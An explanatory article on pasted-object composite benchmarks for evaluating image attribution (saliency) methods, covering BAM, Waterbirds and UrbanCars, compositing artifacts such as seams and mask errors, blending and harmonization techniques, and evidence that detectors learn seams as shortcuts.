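# Pasted-object images as tests of attribution methods: compositing artifacts and the limits of realism

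## What is a pasted-object benchmark, and why paste objects at all?

A pasted-object benchmark is a set of test images made by cutting objects out of some photographs and pasting them into others. Researchers use these composites to test attribution methods (many papers call them saliency methods), which score each pixel or region of an input by its importance to a model's output. For example, a tester might paste a dog from one photograph into a bedroom from another. The tester then knows which pixels belong to the dog and which to the bedroom, and has also chosen to put that dog in that bedroom. In an ordinary photograph, someone can outline the dog by hand, but the tester didn't choose the room it was in.

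### Classifiers and attribution maps

An image classifier is a function f that takes the d pixel values of an image and returns m scores, one for each label it can assign. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Training on labelled images shapes f, but ordinary training doesn't dictate which parts of an image f must use, so f can rely on any feature that separates the labels. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is about. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) describes a familiar symptom of a shortcut, in which a classifier may recognise a car with road beneath it but fail on the same car pasted over clouds.

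An attribution map displays an attribution method's scores over the image, usually as a heat map. The scores are meant to show how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer. A map can be correct even if the highlighted pixels make no sense to a person. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that looks for tumours in X-ray images. If every tumour image in the training data has a small cross at the bottom, the classifier will learn to look for the cross. A correct map will then highlight the cross, and a doctor who expected to see the tumour will call it a bad map.

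Five methods recur in this literature:

- The plain gradient is the derivative of a label's score with respect to each pixel. It measures how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly.
- Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by the pixel's own value, so the look of the image enters the map directly.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and accumulates gradients along the straight path from there to the real image x. It then multiplies the result by the difference x − x′.
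- Guided Backpropagation sends a signal backwards from the label's score to the pixels, much as the gradient does, but discards negative values on the way.
- Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer of the network instead of at the pixels. It weights that layer's internal feature maps by the gradient of the label's score and adds them up. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels this layer often has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, so the resulting map is a soft blob.

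Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared all five methods, along with some variants, on the same images and classifiers. The maps look different, and Yang and Kim remark that it is hard to tell by eye which method is doing better. Their benchmark, BAM, is the running example from here on.

### Why ordinary photographs do not settle the matter

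Checking an attribution map requires knowing which pixels the classifier used, and nobody knows that for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs. Testers usually substitute a human outline of the object. In the "pointing game", they measure how much the highlighted region overlaps with the region a person would expect to matter, for instance by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover.

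Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, explain why the pointing game can give a correct saliency map a low score. A classifier that detects baseball bats may rely on the hitter and the glove, which nearly always appear with a bat. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and the glove, and it would score poorly because it misses the bat. High test accuracy doesn't rule this out, since a shortcut present in both training and test images also produces high accuracy. The score therefore depends both on whether the map is right about the model and on whether the model uses the right features, so the pointing game fails in just the cases where people want saliency methods.

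*Saliency-Bench* (2023), a collection of eight datasets with annotated explanations, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from alignment, which is how well it matches human understanding or an annotated answer. Comparing an explanation with a human outline measures alignment. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, call the comparison of scores with human expectation a confirmation bias. Drawing the outline more carefully does not help. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that some bird species appear in photographs only against trees. If the classifier has learned the trees, even a precise outline of the bird is the wrong answer.

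There is some direct evidence that object outlines are a misleading standard for judging attribution maps. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) used noise to measure how sensitive different models were to the object and to the background, and found large differences between models. Yet the average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and object outlines was similar across those models. Either the maps or the overlap score failed to reflect a difference that the noise test detected.

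Testers can also evaluate a map without outlines by deleting the pixels it scores highest and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Yang and Kim object that an image with holes in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images on which the classifier trained. Accuracy may fall because the holes are unfamiliar, not because the deleted pixels were important. Retraining the classifier on images with holes fixes this, but it produces a new classifier, and the maps explain the old one. Scores of this kind can also reward uninformative maps. Domeniconi and colleagues discuss Average Drop, which is computed by showing the classifier only the pixels that a map emphasises. A smaller loss of confidence gives a better score, so a map that marks every pixel as fully important gets the best score possible.

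### What pasting adds

Pasting objects into scenes lets a tester control which features are useful for a classifier to learn. In ordinary photographs, airplanes tend to appear in the sky and ships on the sea, so a classifier can use either the object or the scene. With composites, the tester can remove this correlation by putting every object into every scene equally often, or strengthen it until the scene alone predicts the label.

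*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) placed all birds in front of a sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. When shown skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, the classifier separated them with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the scenes. A good attribution map for that classifier should highlight the background, and the experimenters could compare each method's maps with masks they already had.

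The pasting itself follows a short formula, which *Fast Multi-Level Foreground Estimation* (2020) calls the compositing equation:

I = M · F + (1 − M) · B

I is the finished image. F is the foreground, the photograph that supplies the object, after the tester has scaled and positioned it. B is the background photograph. M is the mask, a map the same size as the image that marks which pixels belong to the object. The dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, as *FurryGAN* (2022) explains for the same formula. Where M is 1, the finished image has the object's colour, and where M is 0, it has the scene's colour. Values in between mix the two. For example, if M is 0.5 and a pixel's brightness is 200 in F and 100 in B, its brightness in the finished image is 150. These in-between values suit hair, fur and other soft edges, which a mask of only ones and zeros would cut off sharply.

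Taking F directly from the object's original photograph is good enough only if M is close to 0 or 1 everywhere, because colours along a soft edge include some of the old background.

Testers can also use drawn images instead of photographs. Kim and colleagues tested saliency methods on white letters and boxes against black, and Domeniconi and colleagues used coloured geometric shapes over pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Drawn images give the tester even more control than pasted ones. They also allow tests that pasted-object benchmarks have mostly left out, such as those using a classifier whose answer depends on a combination of several things in the picture. Kim and colleagues found that methods which did reasonably well with a single decisive region did much worse with combinations. But drawn images don't closely resemble the pictures on which people use attribution methods.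 Composites, which Yang and Kim call "semi-natural", are a compromise because they combine photographs of real things, such as dogs and bedrooms, in an arrangement that the tester controls.

### How BAM works

For BAM, Yang and Kim took objects from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects, and scenes from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. They used 10 object classes, such as backpack, bird and dog, and 10 scene classes, such as bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. They left out scenes that already contained an object from any of the 10 classes, so any dog in an image is a pasted one. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and pasted it at a random position. They made 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations of object and scene class, or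 100,000 in total.

Each image has an object label and a scene label, and Yang and Kim trained one classifier to predict each. Both are standard ResNet-50 networks that were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then trained on the same BAM images. When an image contains a dog, the object classifier has to identify it, but the dog doesn't help the scene classifier because dogs appear equally often in all 10 scenes.

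Yang and Kim did not take this for granted. They tested both classifiers with one half of the picture missing:

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Composites | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene with nothing pasted | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With 10 classes, guessing gives 10%. Each classifier collapses without its own half of the picture and does slightly better without the other half.

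These figures support only a comparison. Nobody knows how important the dog's pixels are to the scene classifier in absolute terms, and Yang and Kim do not claim that their importance is exactly zero. The dog matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, so a sound attribution method should score it higher for the object classifier. If a map for the scene classifier gives the dog more importance than the patch of bedroom it covers, that is a false positive attribution, meaning high importance given to pixels that matter little to the model. BAM's metrics count such errors by comparing two models or two inputs.

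BAM also has a graded version, for which Yang and Kim trained 10 more scene classifiers and varied the number of scene classes in which a dog always appears, from one to all 10. When only bamboo forests have dogs, a dog is an excellent clue to the scene, and accuracy on bamboo forests falls from 97% to 78% once the dogs are removed. When all 10 scenes have dogs, removing them lowers accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The drop does not change perfectly smoothly in between, but testers can still use the number of classes with dogs to vary the dog's importance, and a good attribution method's scores should change with it.

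### Waterbirds and UrbanCars

Two other sets of composites that come up often were built to measure how far a classifier depends on the background, not to test attribution methods. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made one of them, Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst combination of bird and background.

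UrbanCars, introduced in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), has two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a city car or a country car in the middle of a city or country scene, with a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, pasted on the right. In training, the scene and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The car masks came from an automatic segmentation model, according to the paper's 2023 supplement, so the accuracy of their edges depends on that model's predictions.

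Work on attribution later adopted both sets. *ExMap* (2024) uses explanation heatmaps to make classifiers rely less on shortcuts, with Waterbirds and UrbanCars among its datasets. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for Waterbirds that highlight the water in one group of images and the bird's body in another, and takes them as evidence of what the model uses in each group. In *Inference Dynamics* (2026), Wang and Lu study how the influence of a visual cue spreads through a network. They chose the two sets because their shortcuts are easy to locate and control. They rebuilt matching images with the original pasting procedures, so the new images also contain any marks those procedures leave.

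### Two assumptions

Pasting an object into a scene adds properties that come from neither the object nor the scene. These are called compositing artifacts. The most obvious is the seam, the discontinuity along the border of the pasted region. Pasted-object benchmarks assume that these artifacts don't matter.

The first assumption is that the model responds to the object and the scene, not to the pasting. BAM's accuracy figures cannot confirm this, because removing the pasted object from a scene also removes the seam, and an object on plain grey still has a border. Li ran a more direct check on 20 classifiers by pasting 800 objects back onto their own surroundings. The number of correct answers changed by more than 8 for 2 of the classifiers on one set of photographs and for 6 on another. Since gains and losses cancel in this count, more individual answers could have changed.

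The second assumption is that the attribution method also responds to the object and the scene rather than to the pasting. This could fail even if the first assumption holds. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that a watermark stood out in the maps of all five methods it tested, including maps for models whose training images had no watermark. A seam may stand out in the same way.

An attribution map that highlights the seam around a pasted dog may be right or wrong, depending on whether the scene classifier uses the seam. If the classifier does use it, the map is correct, but a tester who assumes that nothing about the pasted dog matters to the classifier will record a false positive. If the classifier ignores the seam, the method has made a real error, though it may never make that error on unedited photographs.

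## What does pasting add to an image besides the object?

Besides the seam, a composite usually has several less visible marks of pasting. Image composition researchers try to remove these marks so that composites look like photographs, while image forensics researchers measure them to expose fakes. *DocQT* (2026) notes that inconsistencies in noise, compression and boundaries can reveal an edit even when the picture looks convincing.

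### The seam

Suppose a row of pixels crosses from a scene with brightness 80 into a pasted object with brightness 200. With a hard mask (only ones and zeros), the brightness jumps by 120 between two neighbouring pixels. Feathering replaces the mask's hard border with a ramp. If the mask value M rises through 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the compositing equation gives 80, 104, 128, 152, 176 and 200, so the brightness rises in five steps of 24.

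The simplest edge filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour:

| Mask | Row of pixels | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80, 80, 80, 80, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 0, 0, 120, 0, 0, 0 |
| Feathered | 80, 80, 104, 128, 152, 176, 200, 200 | 0, 24, 24, 24, 24, 24, 0 |

Each output adds up to 120, so feathering spreads the change over more pixels without reducing the total. A detector that flags only outputs above 50 finds the hard seam and misses the feathered one, but a filter that compares pixels five places apart peaks at 120 for both.

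A white dog on a dark sofa can produce the same jump in brightness in an ordinary photograph. Columbia University's *Columbia Image Splicing Detection Evaluation Dataset* (2004) includes natural edges as well as pasted ones. It contains 933 authentic and 912 spliced image blocks of 128 by 128 pixels, and 753 of the authentic blocks show a natural boundary between two regions. Its makers pasted objects without smoothing the edges. To do well on these blocks, a detector has to distinguish pasted borders from natural ones. One likely difference is that a camera's lens and sensor spread most natural edges over a few pixels, while a hard mask cuts between one pixel and the next.

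### Errors in the mask

Where the mask's outline falls outside the dog, the pasted cutout includes a rim of the old background, and where it falls inside, the cutout is missing some fur or a leg.

BAM takes its object outlines from COCO, whose annotators clicked points around each object to make a polygon. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of these masks and found coarse edges throughout. The drawing tool also could not erase the inside of a polygon, so the mask of a cup covers the hole in its handle, and pasting the cup also pastes the background visible through that hole. Some annotators drew the outline of a television straight across figurines standing in front of it, so the figurines are pasted along with the television.

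Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024), in *Sfumato Supervision*, compared COCO masks with outlines of the same photographs from the LVIS dataset, which they treat as better but not perfect. For large objects, the area shared by the two masks averaged 88% of the total area they covered. Within a narrow band along the outlines, the figure fell to 63%, so a mask can cover nearly all of an object and still follow its outline badly.

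Automatic masks are not clearly better than COCO's own. SAM2, a segmentation model that draws a mask when a user marks an object, scored 74% on the band measure across objects of all sizes when given a tight box around each one, compared with 73% for COCO's masks. When given a single point instead, SAM2 often selected only part of a large object, such as a person's shirt.

These errors are typically a few pixels wide, and their width scales with the object's size. A 4-pixel rim shrinks to 2 pixels if the tester scales the object down by half before pasting it.

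### Colour, light and shadow

A dog pasted from a sunny photograph into a lamp-lit bedroom looks wrong. Its colours may be too blue, and its bright side may face away from the lamp. *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics* (2024) describes several tests for such mismatches. Investigators can estimate the direction of light on different objects, check whether all the shadows fit one light source, or compare the colour of the illumination across objects. These tests need whole surfaces or several objects, so a small patch at the pasted object's border is not enough.

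Unlike most compositing artifacts, a missing shadow lies outside the pasted object. Pasting changes nothing outside the mask, so however good the mask is, a pasted dog casts no shadow on the floor and doesn't appear in a mirror, and a pasted lamp doesn't light the wall. A tester counts the floor beneath the dog's paws as part of the scene, even though the shadow is missing there because the dog was pasted in.

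### Sharpness, noise and file history

The two photographs in a composite usually come from different cameras and may differ in focus and resolution. Rescaling the object also leaves a trace, because resampling creates periodic patterns among neighbouring pixels. Forensic researchers have long used these patterns, as *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) describes.

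Each camera sensor also leaves a faint fixed pattern in its images, because some of its pixels respond to light slightly more strongly than others. *SPN-CNN* (2020) explains that inserted content removes or weakens this pattern in the affected region. An investigator can look for the gap by testing the image one small window at a time. Smaller windows can locate smaller edits, but they make each test less reliable. *Noiseprint* (2018) instead uses a neural network to extract the traces left by a camera model. Given a 128-by-128-pixel crop, it told three camera models apart with 100% accuracy, compared with 77% for the sensor pattern. Its errors came mostly from strongly textured regions, so fur and foliage are probably hard cases.

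JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves faint discontinuities along their borders. A pasted object has its own grid of blocks, which, without rescaling, lines up with the background's grid at only one in 64 random positions. Shrinking the object by half puts its block borders 4 pixels apart instead of 8. Saving the composite as a JPEG compresses the image again. Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, explains that traces of double compression can then appear everywhere except in the pasted region.

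It is less clear how much of this reaches a classifier. According to *Semantic Manipulation Localization* (2026), blurring, JPEG compression and added noise commonly weaken forensic traces. Shrinking an image to a classifier's input size also mixes neighbouring pixels. Forensic results show that specialised tools can detect these traces, but they do not show that a classifier does.

### Size, perspective and support

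Pasting can introduce placement faults: a pasted dog may be as tall as a wardrobe or hang in the air. *OPA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists five such faults: wrong size, no support, an unsuitable location, impossible overlap with other objects, and mismatched perspective. Liu and colleagues asked people to judge these faults. Edge filters cannot measure them because they depend on how the object relates to the rest of the scene.

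They pasted COCO objects into photographs that a classifier had picked as suitable, and used another classifier to discard the most obviously unreasonable results. Four annotators then judged whether the placement in each remaining image was reasonable, and the dataset includes only the images on which all four agreed. Even so, 48,506 of its 73,470 composites have an unreasonable placement. Yang and Kim describe no such filtering for BAM, so its share of unreasonable placements is probably higher.

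Liu and colleagues also kept unedited photographs out of the dataset. They worried that a model trained to recognise reasonable placement might instead separate photographs from composites by the marks of pasting, such as jagged borders or mismatched light.

### An object where it never occurs

*Making Images Real Again* (Niu, Cong and colleagues, 2021, since extended to models from 2026), a survey of image composition, lists a zebra in a living room among the faults of a composite. That makes sense if the aim is a believable picture, but for testing attribution methods, the odd pairing is part of the image's content rather than a fault of pasting. A photograph of a real zebra in a living room would have no seam. A dog pasted back into its own photograph may still have one, even though its setting is ordinary.

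The odd pairings are also there on purpose. If a tester kept only the plausible ones, the correlation between object and scene would return.

### Softening or refilling the border

Many people still paste objects without blending. Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026), in *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, pasted car parts onto generated backgrounds. They acknowledge mismatched light, inconsistent shadows and colour gaps at the border, and leave comparing blending methods to future work.

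Feathering is the easiest way to soften the seam, and blurring the border with a Gaussian filter has a similar effect. Both also blur fine details such as whiskers and can leave a ghostly fringe. If the mask included a rim of old background, feathering mixes that rim into the new scene without removing it. Neither method changes the dog's overall colour or lighting, or adds its missing shadow.

*DeePaste* (Kassel and Werman, 2021) discards the object's border and generates a new one. It removes the band between a slightly expanded and a slightly shrunken outline of the mask, and a neural network fills the gap with new content, a process called inpainting. This can remove a rim of old background if the rim is narrower than the band. However, the new border is invented, and Kassel and Werman say that the results are not graphically perfect.

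*Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) makes several copies of each training composite, with the same object in the same place, and varies only the blending. The pasting marks remain, but any one kind of border becomes a poor clue to the object. The next section discusses whether models then ignore the border.

### Poisson blending

Poisson blending keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the object and gives up their absolute values. It looks for new pixel values f inside the mask that minimise the sum of

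|∇f − ∇F|²

on the condition that f equals the scene B along the border. F is the original object, and ∇ stands for the differences between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose five object pixels in a row all have brightness 200, and the scene has brightness 80 at the left border and 140 at the right. Because the object pixels are equally bright, the method replaces them with the flattest row that starts at 80 and ends at 140, which is 80, 95, 110, 125, 140. This removes the seam but also the object's original brightness. A white dog pasted onto a dark carpet turns dark in the same way, because the correction needed at the border spreads through the whole body.

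Niu and colleagues report that Poisson blending can let background colours seep into the object and distort it, so they recommend it only when the colours on both sides of the border should be close anyway. Kassel and Werman found that it often hid large parts of the object. *Scene-Consistent Illumination Transfer for Inserted Advertising Graphics* (2026) points out that the method also does not infer what light should fall on the object. Because Poisson blending copies differences between neighbouring pixels, it copies the object's noise along with detail such as fur.

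### Learned harmonization

Harmonization adjusts the object's colours and brightness to suit the scene. Older methods matched simple statistics, such as average colour, between the object and the background. Newer ones train a neural network on pairs of images, each with a mismatched composite and a correct version. No real photograph shows the pasted object in its new scene, so researchers often recolour one object in a real photograph and train the network to restore the original. Niu and colleagues caution that such recolouring may not reflect how light varies in nature.

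Harmonization is difficult partly because a pixel of medium brightness may come from pale fur in dim light or dark fur in bright light. *Geometry-Driven Shadow Harmonisation for Composited Faces* (2026) criticises learned harmonization for not separating a wrong surface colour from wrong shading. The advertising paper adds that these systems work well when their training images include the kind of composite being harmonized. Niu and colleagues still find that they have trouble with complex lighting and with large differences between object and scene. Harmonization also doesn't change the floor, so the object's shadow is still missing.

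### Generated shadows

Shadow generators change the scene's pixels instead of the object's. Some estimate the scene's shape and the light's position, then render a shadow. Others train on pairs of images with and without the shadow. According to Niu and colleagues, diffusion models give reasonable results in simple scenes, often fail in complex ones, and produce shadows whose contours lack realistic detail.

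The marks of editing can easily mislead a network. People made the training images for SGRNet, a shadow generator, by removing shadows from real photographs by hand. Niu and colleagues observed that SGRNet tended to pick up the traces of this removal, and sometimes matched the correct shadow perfectly as a result. Fresh composites don't contain these traces, so SGRNet can't use them there.

### Repairing everything at once

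The newest systems try to relight the object and add its shadow at the same time. *A Bridge from Paste to Place* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one called Paste2Place and compared it with 11 other systems on 1,250 composites that had a correct version. Its mean squared error inside the object was 713, against 3,091 for the next best system. The square roots give typical errors of about 27 and 56 brightness levels out of 255. Fifteen volunteers also rated 250 other composites that had no correct version. Paste2Place averaged 4.01 out of 5, but about a quarter of its ratings were below "good".

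Whole-image scores can hide differences in error inside the pasted object, because most of each picture is background that needs no change. Paste2Place scored 0.943 on a standard measure of similarity to the correct image and MV-CoLight, the next best system, scored 0.938, but MV-CoLight's error inside the object was more than four times larger. Zhou, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *BOOTPLACE*, reject two popular realism measures because they miss artifacts along borders. A benchmark that reports only such scores may still have visible seams.

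These repairs also create problems for someone testing attribution methods. Several of the systems in the Paste2Place comparison redrew the lettering on a bottle, so the object no longer quite matched the one in the original photograph. A generated shadow lies on the floor but exists only because of the dog, so the tester must decide whether the object or the scene should get credit for those pixels. Systems built on latent diffusion models, including Paste2Place, also pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, which adds its own artifacts.

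### Two senses of out-of-distribution

BAM's classifiers learned from ImageNet photographs first and then from composites. Composites are often described as out-of-distribution, which is true relative to the ImageNet photographs, because ordinary photographs have no pasted objects with mismatched light and missing shadows. Yang and Kim describe their inputs as in-distribution, which is true of the composites only relative to the second training set. That description doesn't apply if a tester skips the second round of training and shows composites to a standard ImageNet classifier.

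Training on composites makes the seam familiar to the classifier, but the seam can still affect its predictions, and the classifier can even learn to use the seam as a cue.

An untouched bedroom scene resembles the photographs used for pretraining, but it differs from the later training images of BAM's scene classifier, which all contained a pasted object. This difference did no obvious harm to the classifier's accuracy. However, one of BAM's metrics compares the attribution map for a composite with the map for the same scene without the object, and the composite differs from the original scene in the marks left by pasting as well as in the object itself.

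## Do models respond to the marks of pasting?

Neural networks can detect even a faint seam, and some learn to depend heavily on seams when these help predict the label in their training data. The strongest evidence comes from object detectors and face-forgery detectors, and only part of it applies to the object classifiers in pasted-object benchmarks.

### Object detectors trained on composites

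An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names it. In *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), Dwibedi and colleagues trained one to find particular household products, such as a certain brand of cereal. They made the training images by cutting the products out of photographs and pasting them into pictures of indoor scenes, then tested the detector on photographs of real kitchens. Those photographs have no seams from pasting, so a detector that had learned to look for seams would do badly on them.

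The experiment varied the blending in the training composites and kept the test photographs the same. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the products and reports fewer that aren't there.

| Blending in the training composites | mAP in real kitchens |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur along the border | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending | 58.4 |
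| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| The mixture, with each scene repeated under different blends | 73.7 |

In an unblended training composite, every product has a seam and the rest of the scene doesn't, so a detector can reduce its training errors by finding seams instead of learning what a cereal box looks like. With a mixture of blending methods, some boxes have a hard edge, some a soft fringe and some hardly any jump in brightness. The detector can no longer find every box by looking for one kind of border, but it can still use the printing on the box. Repeating a scene with different blending discourages reliance on borders more directly. The correct answer is the same for every copy, so a detector whose answer changes with the border must be wrong on at least one of them.

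Using one smoother blend everywhere doesn't have this effect, because a detector can learn to look for a soft fringe just as it can learn to look for a hard edge. Poisson blending also changes the product's colours. When it replaced no blending, the score for a bag of rice fell from 57.7 to 20.7, though the score for a box of popcorn rose from 59.0 to 73.5. Dwibedi and colleagues do not establish which of these problems made Poisson blending worse than no blending. It did no such harm as part of the mixture, where the detector also saw the products in their original colours.

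The 3-point average gain from Gaussian blur is weaker evidence than it looks, because blurring raised the score for only 4 of the 11 products and lowered it for the other 7. Most of the net gain came from a can of Pringles, whose score rose from 38.7 to 65.7. Without it, the average gain would be 0.6 points. The evidence for the mixture is stronger, because it beat unblended pasting on 9 of the 11 products.

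Dwibedi and colleagues also pasted in objects that the detector was supposed to ignore, so a seam no longer guaranteed that a product was there. The score rose from 73.7 to 76.2. However, the extra objects also made the training scenes more cluttered, like real kitchens, so the gain can't all be credited to making seams a less reliable clue. Training on real kitchen photographs still gave a higher score, 86.3.

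Misplaced objects seem to have mattered less than bad borders. The products could end up anywhere, including in mid-air. A rival method that placed them on flat surfaces such as table tops scored only 51.7, though it used different background photographs, so its score may not reflect placement alone.

### Later detectors that did not need blending

Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, found that blending pasted objects into the new image was unnecessary. While training models to outline every object in a photograph, they pasted random objects from one COCO photograph into another regardless of context, so a giraffe might appear next to a soccer player. This raised one model's bounding-box score from 48.5 to 50.0. Smoothing the pasted objects' edges with a Gaussian filter worked about as well as leaving them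 hard.

The apparent contradiction with the 2017 result may come from a difference in which training objects have seams. In the kitchen study, the detector learned only from products that had been cut out and pasted. Ghiasi and colleagues pasted objects into photographs that already contained labelled objects. A model that relied only on seams would miss the original objects, so their model had to learn what objects look like. Their training set was also much larger, at 118,000 photographs, and they resized the pictures to between a tenth and twice their original size. That variety may have helped too.

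Others have since reported much the same. *Humans need not label more humans* (2022) pasted people in front of other people to train models for crowded scenes, and found that efforts to make the composites realistic usually made the models worse. In *Bg-Mix*, Srivastava, Grah and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find virus particles in electron microscope images, using composites for about half of the training images and untouched images for the rest. Whether the pasted edges were hard or blurred hardly mattered. In 18 pairs of otherwise identical set-ups, hard edges did better in 11, blurred edges did better in 6, and one pair tied. The average gain over training without composites was 1.1 points with hard edges and 0.8 with blurred ones.

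### Face-forgery detectors

A face-forgery detector classifies an image as real or forged. Many forgeries are made by alpha blending, which uses the compositing equation to insert a generated face into a real video frame. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) proposed that recent detectors succeed mainly by finding traces of this blending rather than flaws in the generated face.

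To test this, they made "forgeries" that contained no generated content. They took frames from 178 real videos, brightened the face by 10% to 100%, and put it back in the same place using either a hard mask or one softened with a Gaussian blur. On skin with a brightness of 150, a 10% change makes a jump of only 15 levels at the border. Since a detector might react to brightness alone, they also brightened whole frames by the same amount and counted these as real.

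The score is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 50%. With the hard mask, a detector called GenD-PE scored over 96% at a brightness change of 10%. With a soft edge, it reached that score only at a change of about 60%. So this detector responded far more strongly to the seam than to the mismatch in brightness.

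Two other detectors, Effort and ForAda, scored about 80% and 78% on a 10% brightness change with a hard edge, and both reached about 98% when the change was 20%. A fourth, FS-VFM, reacted much less and levelled off at about 75% even when the face was twice as bright. All four had learned from the same collection of forgeries, so that collection alone does not explain the difference. FS-VFM had first learned from large numbers of unlabelled faces, which may have given it other features to use.

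In a second experiment, Yermakov and colleagues changed whether the seam was associated with real or forged faces during training. They added 720 self-blended faces, which are real faces blended with slightly altered copies of themselves, to a training set of 720 real and 2,880 forged examples. They labelled the added faces either all as real or all as forged, then measured the average AUROC over 15 test collections. They repeated the experiment with Poisson blending and with Laplacian blending, which merges coarse and fine detail over different widths.

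| Blending used for the added faces | Labelled real | Labelled forged |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha blending | 82.8% | 91.1% |
| Poisson | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Laplacian | 87.3% | 89.3% |

Without any added faces, the average was 89.3%, so labelling alpha-blended faces as real lowered it by 6.5 points. The added images contain no generated faces, so they should have done little harm to a detector that relied on flaws in generated faces. The average fell because the detector had learned to treat a blended border as a sign of forgery.

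The detector still scored 82.8%, far above guessing, so it had other clues. The drop can't be attributed to the border alone, because a self-blended face differs slightly from its surroundings in other ways too. The smaller losses for Poisson and Laplacian blending suggest that a network can learn to ignore one kind of border and still use another. That fits the kitchen results, where a mixture of blends worked better than any single blend.

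On one collection of faces generated as a whole, with nothing pasted, GenD-PE scored 23.9%, well below guessing. It usually rated the generated faces as less suspicious than the real ones. A detector that takes the lack of a seam as a sign of a real face would make this mistake, but the generated images may also differ from real photographs in other ways.

### When a seam becomes a shortcut

For a seam to become a shortcut, it must vary with the label in the training data. If S is some property of the seam and Y is the label, a model can gain by using S only when

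P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

which means that knowing S changes the odds of the label. Suppose a training set contains 500 dogs and 500 backpacks. If a tester pastes all 1,000 into scenes, then half of the images with a seam show dogs, and finding the seam is no better than guessing. If the tester pastes only the dogs and uses ordinary photographs for the backpacks, every image with a seam shows a dog. A classifier could then get every training image right without learning anything about dogs.

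The marks of pasting help forgery detectors predict the right answer in training, since pasting is a large part of what makes the images in their training sets forgeries. They also help object detectors trained only on composites, even if every image has a seam, because a detector gives an answer for each region of an image and the seam separates the regions with a product from those without one. A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so a seam that appears in every image can't help it in this way.

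The results for forgery detectors show that networks can detect a seam, even in images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for object classifiers too. In the relabelling experiment, Yermakov and colleagues adjusted only about 106,000 of the network's 316 million parameters, so a general-purpose image model probably already contains most of what is needed to recognise a blended border. But these results don't show that an object classifier would give the seam any weight, because its training may never have rewarded it for doing so.

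The condition also concerns what a model can gain in training. A classifier trained only on images without seams cannot have learned a rule about seams, but an unfamiliar border may still disturb its output.

### Object classifiers trained on ordinary photographs

ImageNet-9, an older set of composites, helps separate this disturbance from the effect of the background. For *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. They cut out the objects with an automatic tool and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, where they had first covered the original object with copies of a strip from the surrounding scene.

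In the Mixed-Same version, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, so a dog might be placed on the lawn from another dog photograph. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so the dog might be placed on a coral reef. Both versions have pasted borders, mask errors and patched backgrounds, so Mixed-Same serves as a control for the processing, and the difference in accuracy between the two versions measures the effect of the background's class.

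These results are for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine broad classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The ImageNet network lost 13.9 points between the originals and Mixed-Same, where the background still had the right class, and another 6.0 between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, where the background class changed. The other network lost 6.4 and 14.3 points in the same two steps, so the change of background class lowered its score by more than twice as much. Comparing the originals directly with Mixed-Rand, without Mixed-Same as a control, would hide this difference because the total losses were similar, at 19.9 and 20.7 points.

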